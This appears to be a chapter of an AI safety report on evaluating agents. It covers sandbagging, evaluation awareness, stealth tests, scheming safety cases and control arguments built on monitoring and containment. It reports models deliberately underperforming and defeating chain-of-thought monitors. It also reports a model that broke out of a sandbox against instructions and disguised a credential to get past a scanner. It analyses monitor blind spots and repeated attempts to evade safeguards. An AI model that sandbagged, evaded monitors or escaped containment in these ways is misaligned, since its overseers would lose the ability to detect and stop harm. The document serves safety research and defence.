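*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (AISI, 2025) studied how well testers can detect sandbagging. A red team trained some models to underperform but not others, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. A model counted as a sandbagger only if its score on at least one task rose by at least 10 percentage points once the red team unlocked the model. The red team could also design honest models to look suspicious, so a blue team that accused every model would do badly.

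The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. That is a problem for an investigator who wants to know whether it was, but the company with the server mainly needs the higher score.

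These models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, and the study calls this an imperfect proxy for a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal. Such a model might respond differently to training. The company also needs a correct demonstration, which is easy to supply for a practice challenge but not for a break-in that nobody on its red team can carry out.

Later results on detection are no more encouraging. According to a summary of the GPT-6 Astra system card by MindStudio, a software company, monitors rarely caught the model when researchers asked it to give worse answers on purpose and conceal this. MindStudio also reports that OpenAI concluded evaluators would probably not reliably catch the model if it sandbagged covertly without being asked.

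There is less evidence that models sandbag unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove the ability. OpenAI reports in its playbook that the model still answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a third task. When Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with this incentive and 0% of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty. If so, its high scores are only weak evidence that it wouldn't sandbag on a dangerous-ability test that it didn't recognise in the same way.

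### What awareness does to tests of ability and inclination

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It raises two questions that need different answers: whether it distorts measures of ability (what an agent can do), and whether it distorts measures of inclination (what the agent tends to do when it has a choice).

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) puts the difficulty in a formula. It describes an agent's behaviour as

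$$\pi(a \mid x, r),$$

the probability of an action $a$ given an input $x$ and a setting $r$, where $r$ stands for test or real use. The tester sees inputs and actions but has to infer how the behaviour depends on $r$. Two agents can therefore have identical test records and behave differently at work.

An agent's ability to recognise tests can directly weaken the evidence they provide about its inclinations. Whether the coding agent leaves restricted files alone is a choice, and that choice may depend partly on the chance of getting caught. An agent that takes files only when it expects no one to notice would pass every test it recognised.

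Knowing that it is being tested does not in itself make an agent worse at hacking. An agent that recognises the practice server and still tries its hardest will get an accurate score. Awareness can lower the score when it gives the agent a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports, from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills may also openly refuse to take part, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier studies that link spontaneous awareness with more refusals.

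There is fairly strong evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its inclination to misbehave. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed references to a test from the models' reasoning and less common when they added them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested may account for some of the improvement.

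Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave more safely. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control a simulated robot, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, though, a model noted in its reasoning that refusing might be the safe answer, guessed that the test required it to comply, and carried out the task.

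An agent that suspects it is being tested may even look more dangerous than it is. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with its cyber classifiers switched off, and the model attacked software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. The transcripts and earlier incidents still led AISI to think that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

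### How often models recognise a test

Reported rates of evaluation awareness have risen steeply. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. By 2026, Apollo had found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

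These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. *SayDo* found suspicion of being tested in 19% of single-exchange episodes but only 6% of those in which the model went on controlling the robot, and most of these came from one model.

Most such figures also count only the awareness that a model writes down. When researchers asked models whether a transcript came from a test, the answers were much better than chance. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. However, all the models labelled too many transcripts as tests. An agent with that bias would sometimes behave well in real use because it thought it was being tested, which is slightly reassuring but too weak a basis for a safety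 case.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with production

In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in real use. They ran six models on a safety test of whether an agent respects warnings, and matched the test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

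All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite. The models also wrote about being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's belief about what the test measured affected its success more than whether it noticed the test. When the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 46.1% across all attempts. When it instead inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning itself for a planted instruction. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, warns of a similar effect, in which an agent may take more risks if it thinks the test is about getting work done and may refuse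 harmless tasks if it thinks the test is about safety.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. The comparison of attempts also does not rule out that some scenarios were both more confusing and harder. Even so, the study is evidence against a simple correction, such as assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour, because for these models it would have adjusted the test results in the wrong direction.

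OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so a developer can use such scores to choose between two agents. But the coding agent's owner, who has promised to keep the probability of a leak below a fixed limit, needs the actual rate, and the test was off by up to 37 points.

### Failures that appeared only in use

Tests can miss a failure even when the agent does not try to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

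The most important difference was persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while this one often kept trying. It was the model that posted benchmark results on GitHub against instructions, and it took an hour to find the sandbox weakness that let it do so. A half-hour test would have wrongly shown that it could not get out. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions to a problem, so it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Many of the individual steps looked acceptable, so a test that judged each action separately could easily have passed the model.

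OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests, with sessions closer in length to real work. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. Finally, it added a monitor that reads the whole session.

OpenAI checked the result by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, including the agent's failed attempt to reach colleagues' machines. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

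The replay is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the model does not repeat the same misbehaviour every time and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. The tests themselves have better support, because OpenAI found that when a model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in production. But a test built from an incident can only check for failures like that incident. AISI, which also found earlier incidents useful for assessing GPT-6 Astra, calls detecting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

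The coding agent's owner could likewise give the agent to 20 engineers before giving it to 500. During that first month, the company would rely on monitoring to catch whatever the tests had missed. The month would count as evidence that the agent can't carry out the break-in only if the agent had tried it.

### Tests built from ordinary use

A developer can build tests from real use without waiting for an incident. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Because the conversations were real, the new model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested about as rarely as models do in production.

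The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts that OpenAI had selected for their difficulty predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, partly because many rates had barely changed.

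Williams and colleagues made their worst error in forecasting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Until it does, a company that uses such a forecast in a safety case should allow for a rate at least 20 times higher.

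Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on what a tool returns. The main experiments left out Codex and covered one reply at a time. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags in these tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may spot inconsistencies in simulated tool responses and change its behaviour, even when the conversation is real.

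The method is better for testing what an agent is inclined to do than what it is able to do. Engineers rarely ask the coding agent to break into a server, so a million of their ordinary requests would show little about whether it could. Fine-tuning the agent on the task is still the better test of ability, but it is a poor test of inclination because training an agent on an honesty test may teach it to pass that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

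### Related models and internal activity

The company can also compare its agent with related models. If a new agent beats its predecessor at ordinary programming but scores lower at finding security flaws, the lower score needs explaining. In biology, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on one group of OpenAI's tests, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The commentator thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, perhaps without any deliberate choice. But the other outside results were mixed, and better elicitation by Sequitur or different questions could produce the same pattern. An odd score is a good reason to fine-tune the model and test it again, but it does not show what caused it. Comparing related models would also miss any habit they all share.

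A model's internal activity may reveal that it knows it is being tested, even if it never writes this down. Researchers have trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to distinguish test-like from deployment-like inputs. They have also altered the activity and changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. A tester could likewise suppress the coding agent's internal signs of recognizing a test and rerun the hacking tasks. If the score rose, the first score was too low.

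If the score stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may register the difference between test and use without changing its behaviour, and that researchers may be unable to change anything by altering a signal they can detect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found at least two variants of written awareness with opposite links to behaviour, and methods for suppressing awareness affected them unevenly. A company could therefore halve the measured rate of awareness without changing the part that makes its agent hold back.

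## Tests of the abilities an agent would need to act covertly

The coding agent knows how to upload a file, so the company can't argue that the agent lacks the skill to leak one. The company may still be able to argue that the agent can't do it unnoticed. Leaking a file unnoticed is harder because the agent would have to work out what the monitor sees and keep its activity looking normal during the leak.

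The argument has three steps: the company would stop any attempt it noticed, so the agent has to go unnoticed; going unnoticed takes certain abilities; and tests show that the agent lacks them. The last step is an inability claim, so it needs the same premises about proxy tasks and elicitation as the claim about breaking into the server. The first step depends on the company, because a clumsy agent can leak the file as easily as a skilful one if nobody reads the logs.

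A developer who argues that an agent cannot act covertly still needs monitoring, and the argument helps to show how good that monitoring has to be. A control argument claims that the monitors would catch an agent that tried to evade them, and whether they would depends partly on how good the agent is at evading them. A test result that supports an inability argument can therefore also serve as a premise of a control argument.

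### Three arguments about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, into three factors:

$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will scheme}).$$

They use the formula to sort the arguments, and doubt that anyone can yet put reliable numbers on its factors. A scheming inability argument, that the agent cannot scheme at all, addresses the first factor. Harm inability and harm control arguments address the third by applying the ordinary inability and control arguments to an agent that does scheme. The trustworthiness argument addresses the middle factor, but they think it is too immature to be more than supporting evidence in a safety case.

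To support a claim of scheming inability, the developer gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, then tests whether it can. To scheme, the model has to realise that someone with opposing goals can affect whether it succeeds, and then act on this by playing along temporarily, evading or weakening oversight, or changing the other party's goals. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming reasoning, which anyone reading the model's output would spot, from obfuscated reasoning, which a reader could miss, and hidden reasoning, which does not appear in the output. If an agent can only scheme visibly, the developer can still detect its plans by having a person or an automated system read its output.

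A harm inability argument requires tests of dangerous skills such as hacking and copying itself to other machines. Balesni and colleagues add three skills that tests for misuse usually leave out: sabotaging AI systems, distorting the results of AI research, and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The argument can be limited to one setting. For example, a model with superhuman persuasion skills can't use them if its only job is to sort messages into two folders.

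The main evidence for harm control comes from a red team that attacks the safeguards and fails. Balesni and colleagues call control arguments "a form of inability arguments" because control arguments also claim that the agent cannot do something, in this case with the safeguards in place. Like other inability arguments, they need a complete list of unacceptable outcomes, realistic test tasks and full elicitation. They also need a red team that is better at defeating the safeguards than the agent is.

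A developer can sometimes rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by showing that the model cannot plan to underperform. But Balesni and colleagues recognise that this argument is circular when the test is meant to measure that ability. An agent may fail a test of scheming because it cannot scheme, or because it schemes well enough to hide that it can. Balesni and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on half of the tests and scoring it on the other half. They also suggest reading the model's reasoning during the test, which is reliable only if the model cannot obfuscate or hide it.

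The paper's invented example shows how the three arguments fit together. An AI company wants an agent to prepare training data for other models, but fears that it will poison the data to misdirect a partner's payments. The scheming inability argument fails because the agent does well on tests of visible scheming, it shows basic ability at obfuscated scheming, and staff will not always see its reasoning. The harm inability argument also fails, because the agent succeeds about half the time when testers tell it to carry out the attack in a simulation.

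The company turns to control, and the red team's results are acceptable only for its third design. In that design, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of these fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed.

This control argument contains several claims about what a model cannot do. In the first design, the company trusts a weaker model to act as the monitor because it failed the tests of visible scheming. In the last design, a classifier reads the agent's internal activity, and the company relies on tests showing that the agent cannot deliberately evade it. The final halving of the risk also depends on the agent making mistakes. If a better agent made none, the risk would double to about 1.5% even if the monitors worked as well as before.

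### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two groups of tests and used them in the inability case that outside reviewers later criticised. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The first is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs, and a basic level would be enough. The second is stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and the model would have to match the best humans at it. Since the harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one does not pose this threat, as *deepmind safety case review* explains.

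There are eleven awareness tests. In one, a settings file limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, and the task needs longer answers. The agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the file. The original paper has five stealth tests, and Google gives results for four. Each stealth test gives the agent an objective to reach without raising suspicion. In one, the agent works in customer support and has to close as many tickets as possible while a separate system occasionally checks that it is following the rules. Breaking the rules saves time but loses points if the system detects it, so an agent that understands how the checks work scores highest.

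Google ran each test 50 times on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, using software that prompted the model to reflect and plan. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Its results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did better on two awareness tests and much worse on one stealth test. Google concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need to undermine human control.

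Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. It is legitimate to use low ability scores to tolerate a worrying result about inclination, but if the scores are wrong, this reason for tolerating the deception no longer holds.

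There are reasons to doubt the scores. Showing that a model is less stealthy than the best humans requires reliable human scores, and those in the original safety case were unreliable. Staff who read the transcripts also found several in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that its environment was artificial, though they found no sandbagging.

In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) objects that safety cases about scheming assert that their evidence is sufficient without measuring whether it is. Two agents can get the same score even if one's logs show what the monitor saw and what the agent was permitted to do, while the other's show only pass or fail. Four sets of agent records scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1 for completeness, and none contained enough information to replay a decision under changed conditions. The sample is tiny and is not direct evidence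 about Google's logs. But a failed stealth test supports a safety case much better if a reviewer can see whether the agent misunderstood the monitor, ran out of time or never tried.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) similarly argues that the company's model had weak deception abilities on complex tasks, but notes that the company lacked high confidence in how well it had elicited them.

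### Results from 2026

By February 2026, the awareness half of the argument had weakened. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one with the settings file. Its results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below its alert threshold, which is set to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the company gave only a summary. If the summary is right, the conclusion still held for this model but relied much more on poor stealth.

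Google then changed how it responds to a bad test result. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* treated the misalignment levels as exploratory and attached no rule about acceptable risk to them. The April 2026 version has a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought.

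Google requires a safety case only for its higher, "critical" levels, so this level does not need one. The new framework also has no counterpart to a second level that Google used in 2025, for a model stealthy enough to undermine control even while someone monitors its reasoning.

That second level would be useful now. Google announced its Argon model in September 2026. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report shows that the model can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when motivated to, though its reasoning is readable by default and avoiding the monitor hurts its performance on hard tasks. He also reports much higher evaluation awareness than before, and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

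The 2025 conclusion is therefore doubtful for Argon. A model that can often defeat a reasoning monitor has at least part of the ability that was missing according to the earlier argument. The drop in performance on hard tasks offers some protection against sabotage that takes long and careful thought, but much less against a simple act such as uploading a file, which our coding agent can do without hard reasoning.

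Google now relies more openly on safeguards. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions so that it can stop the model. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) lists monitoring of the model's reasoning among the safeguards for Carbon, Argon's successor. When Google's teams used Carbon for coding, alerts about serious misaligned behaviour fell by almost 80%. This probably reflects better behaviour, but a model that was better at avoiding the monitors would also produce fewer alerts. Google needs a separate test of stealth to distinguish between these explanations.

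### Whether harm requires these abilities

An agent can do some kinds of harm without hiding anything, including harm that is over before anyone can react. Balesni and colleagues point out that a short run of actions, such as copying out a model's weights, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The coding agent needs no stealth if it can send a restricted file in two seconds and a reviewer reads the alert an hour later. The developer has to address this kind of harm through containment, for example with a network that holds every outgoing file until a monitor has cleared it.

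Agents also cause harm by accident, as the OpenAI agent seems to have done when it uploaded files in order to cite them. A test of scheming would miss this failure, because an agent can take a bad shortcut without being good at deception. Such an agent is usually easier to catch because it doesn't try to avoid the monitor, but the monitor still has to detect careless uploads as well as covert ones.

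A person can also supply a plan that the agent could not have devised. Balesni and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions. A saboteur inside the company could do the same to a model that fails every test of scheming ability. Balesni and colleagues suggest responding to this concern by showing that nobody could have tampered with the training data, that even a tampered model could not do the harm, or that the safeguards would catch it.

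The levels are a matter of judgement. Phuong and colleagues set the level at top human stealth because they were considering severe harm from sabotage, which may require an agent to deceive expert colleagues for a long time. Leaking one customer file is a smaller harm, and an agent might manage it with far less skill. The owner of the coding agent therefore can't assume Google's pass mark applies and has to work out how much stealth would be enough to get past the owner's own monitors.

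### Luck and repeated attempts

An agent that is bad at stealth may still succeed occasionally, and a company that uses it heavily could give it thousands of chances. If the agent fails all 50 attempts at a stealth test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

The usual reply, that a clumsy agent will be caught long before it succeeds, depends on how often failed attempts set off an alert and whether the company acts on the first one. Both depend on more than the agent's abilities. If each attempt has a chance $s$ of succeeding and a chance $c$ of being caught, the agent succeeds before it is caught with probability $s/(s+c)$. This is 9% when $s$ is 6% and $c$ is 60%, but rises to 23% if monitors catch only 20% of attempts.

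Balesni and colleagues note that some safeguards would let an agent keep trying. If a system replaces suspicious work with the output of a weaker, trusted model without alerting anyone, the agent could make many unnoticed attempts. They recommend keeping the details of the safeguards secret and preventing copies of the agent from sharing what they learn about them. For the coding agent, that could mean keeping the monitor's instructions out of the code base it reads.

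Balesni and colleagues describe an agent that misbehaves in only one of every 10,000 good opportunities. A short test of inclination would probably miss this. Tests of ability avoid the problem because the testers tell the agent to try every time, so its reluctance to act does not make the result look safer unless it sandbags (deliberately underperforms).

### Whether ordinary progress brings these abilities

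Developers train models to understand complicated systems and solve problems on their own, and these skills could also help a model act covertly, even though developers don't intend that. For example, an agent that traces a failure to a limit in a settings file and fixes it has passed one of Google's awareness tests, but it has also done what an engineer would want from a debugging tool. As models get better at debugging, they will probably get better at tests like this one too.

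The Gemini results partly support this. Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reports a rise from 31.1% to 77.1% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles and smaller gains in coding. Some awareness scores also rose sharply over the same three months, but stealth scores stayed about the same. So gains in reasoning do not automatically raise stealth scores, at least over one release. Argon's success against monitors of its reasoning suggests that stealth did not lag behind for long.

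According to a reader's comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the paper found that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than 3.0 and 2.5. The reader asks whether this was because 3.1 was more capable, less aligned or more willing to play along with a fictional scenario, which the finding alone doesn't show.

Google DeepMind uses a safety buffer to account for progress between rounds of tests. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the dangerous level. That is sensible when scores rise gradually, but less reassuring when three tests go from inconsistent results to nearly 100% in one release, because the next release could make a similar jump on the stealth tests.

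The buffer also requires someone to run the tests again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), which covers a model released that May, relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the newer model had no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risks. Yet the new model scored 76.2% on a test of coding in a terminal, against 70.3% for 3.1 Pro, and also did better on a test of work with many tools. The judgement may have been right, but a company that gives such a model access to restricted files has good reason to test its stealth directly.

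Balesni and colleagues propose testing at regular steps in general ability and treating an unexpected drop or plateau in a dangerous skill as a possible sign of sandbagging. By that standard, flat stealth scores during a period of rapid progress should be investigated before being treated as reassuring. A developer also needs working monitors before the scores rise. Google lists monitoring, limits on what the model can do, audits and alignment training as possible safeguards for a model that has reached the stealth level, but of these, greater stealth most directly undermines monitoring.

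## The argument that monitoring and containment would prevent harm

The coding agent's owner can't show that the agent is unable to upload a file, and a low stealth score may be out of date within a few months. The company can still make a control argument, that its safeguards would make an upload fail. For the restricted files, the argument has six premises:

1. Monitors cover all the activity through which a file could leave the company.
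2. When the agent takes steps towards a leak, a monitor detects them.
3. The response comes before the file is out.
4. In the meantime, containment limits what the agent can do.
5. All of this holds even if the agent follows the best plan open to it.
6. It continues to hold for the whole six months.

Monitoring stops an attempt at harm only if coverage, detection and response all work. Containment can sometimes make up for a failure in one of them. For example, if the agent's machine has no route to the internet, a direct upload fails even if nobody notices it.

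Clymer and colleagues also require the company to keep the agent's weights secure, a condition that comes before all six. Anyone who steals the weights can run the agent on other machines, where nobody monitors it. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument of this type for an agent that works inside an AI company and could leak sensitive information. The paper comes from AISI and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control.

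### Assuming the worst about the agent

In a control argument, the developer assumes that some agents and users will follow their best strategy for causing the harm. The coding agent's owner makes this assumption so that the argument will hold whatever the agent's goals turn out to be. The owner needn't believe that its agent would behave this way.

Let $a$ be the probability that the agent makes a serious attempt during the window, and $h$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. The risk is

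$$a \times h.$$

To estimate $a$, the company would have to know what the agent does when it expects not to be caught, which is very hard to find out if the agent recognises tests. A control argument sets $a$ to 1, so the risk can be no higher than $h$. The agent's record of good behaviour doesn't affect this bound. If the agent develops a strange habit in training, $h$ stays the same as long as the agent's skills and the safeguards do.

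Assuming that the agent is plotting also covers accidents. A careless agent can only leak a file by a route that a plotting agent could have chosen, so any limit on what the plotting agent's best plan can achieve also applies to the careless agent. The company still has to count attempts, because a careless agent may make the same mistake hundreds of times.

Setting $a$ to 1 makes the standard much stricter. Suppose the company's risk limit is 0.1% and an attempt would succeed 2.8% of the time. If the company could show that the agent makes a serious attempt in at most one window out of 50, the risk would be at most 0.056%, within the limit. If it assumes an attempt in every window, the risk is 2.8%, or 28 times the limit. The company then has to pay for more monitoring, remove some of the agent's permissions, or not use the agent. If the agent is in fact honest, the company gains little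 from these measures except certainty.

A control argument does not depend on the agent behaving well, but it still depends on some other part of the system doing so. Clymer and colleagues describe a set-up in which a "watchdog" model checks an agent's work. They treat the agent and its user as untrustworthy but the watchdog as reliable, and say that the developer must make a separate trustworthiness argument for the watchdog. That argument is easier to make for a small, old model than for a copy of the agent.

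### What the monitors see and recognise

Monitoring coverage is easy to get wrong because a large company runs agents in many places and its engineers keep starting new ones. Suppose the monitors let through 2.8% of attempts in the sessions they cover, but 10% of sessions have no monitor. If the agent makes its attempt in a random session, 12.5% of attempts get through, most of them in unmonitored sessions. An agent that could tell which sessions had no monitor would wait for one. The company should therefore find the unmonitored sessions before it spends much on better detection.

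One solution is to put a check where every agent has to pass. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for stopping agents. Control Room, a service OpenAI announced in November 2026, gives each research job an ID, and the software that generates the model's output checks with Control Room that the job may continue. OpenAI put the check there because its research jobs are scattered and change often, while output passes through a few central pieces of code. Researchers also have to link every job that involves agents to an approved safety case. The company doesn't need a perfect list of jobs, because a job without a valid ID gets no output. But an ID doesn't prove that a monitor is reading the job, so somebody still has to compare the running jobs with those the monitors read.

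A leak by an agent is hard to detect because each step, such as copying a file or changing a permission, can look like an engineer's ordinary work. The standard reply is that the monitor needs to catch only one of the steps.

Suppose the harm needs ten steps and the monitor catches each with a probability of 30%. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten steps go unnoticed is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

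so 2.8% of attempts get through. A monitor that misses most steps can still stop nearly every attempt.

The result is very different if the same weakness makes the monitor miss every step of an attempt. Suppose the monitor can interpret the agent's actions in 30% of attempts and catches every step of those, but can't interpret them in the other 70% and catches nothing. It still catches 30% of all steps, but 70% of attempts now get through, as many as if each attempt gave it one chance to catch the agent instead of ten.

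Real monitors probably fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, the monitor has a blind spot that hides 20% of attempts completely, and it catches 37.5% of the steps in the rest, so the average catch rate per step is again 30%.

| How the misses arise | Attempts that get through, ten steps | Attempts that get through, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 2.8% | 0.08% |
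| A blind spot covers 20% of attempts | 21% | 20% |
| A blind spot covers 70% of attempts | 70% | 70% |

A test that measures only the share of steps caught can't distinguish between the three rows, so the company has to run whole attempts and count how many succeed. Forcing the agent to take more steps also helps little unless the company removes the blind spot.

Clymer and colleagues compare the problem to a car with a separate brake system for each wheel. The car can still stop if one cable snaps, provided the brakes don't all fail together. They suggest that developers list the reasons monitors might fail together and show that each is unlikely. For example, an agent might find one strategy that fools every monitor, or the agent and its monitors might cooperate. Developers can reduce the danger of a single strategy fooling every monitor by having the monitors read different things. A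 monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and one that reads only network traffic will probably have different blind spots, whereas two copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably have the same ones.

### Acting before the harm is done

An alert is useless if it comes too late for anyone to act on it. In the ten-step example with independent misses, suppose the agent can finish the last four steps before anyone reacts. Only alerts on the first six steps can then stop the agent, so the share of attempts that succeed rises from 2.8% to 12%.

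A developer can respond faster by letting programs stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest time between a person or program deciding to stop a job and the end of the model's output. The system also stops the output if Control Room itself breaks down, so agents can't keep running without a stop mechanism. But the 35 seconds don't include the time the monitors need to reach a decision, which may be many minutes. Stopping on the first suspicion would be quicker, but every false alarm would then interrupt honest work.

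For an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a file, the check has to come first. If the company holds only outgoing files for checking and lets the agent edit code freely on its own machine, engineers will notice the delay mainly when the agent sends something out.

Containment gives the company time to read the alert. However, sandboxes and permission systems are software, and software has flaws. An agent that is good at finding security flaws for the company is also good at finding them in its own sandbox, so the same barrier gives less protection as the agent improves. The company can remove connections entirely where possible and place several barriers one behind another. Each barrier the agent has to cross also gives the monitors another chance to detect the attempt.

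OpenAI took this approach after its incidents of 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation. The company's strongest models had tried to get through these layers and found weaknesses, including new paths to the internet. The findings are evidence against the containment as it then stood, but they also show that the models were a capable red team. If the same red team later fails to get through the repaired layers, that will be better evidence that the containment works than a failure by a team that has never found a weakness.

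A developer can't use such strict isolation everywhere. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research, but on alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use a model. The coding agent is in the same position as a model used by staff, because its engineers want it to fetch software packages and read online documentation. Clymer and colleagues suggest limiting a contained system to a few well-monitored channels. For the coding agent, that might mean a single approved route for packages and no other outside connection.

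### The best plan, and six months of change

A company can't rely on its agent to reveal the best plan for evading the safeguards, so a red team has to look for it. The red team faces the same elicitation problems as the inability argument, but it has a narrower question to answer, because it only has to test whether the agent can evade this particular set of safeguards rather than whether it could cause the harm anywhere.

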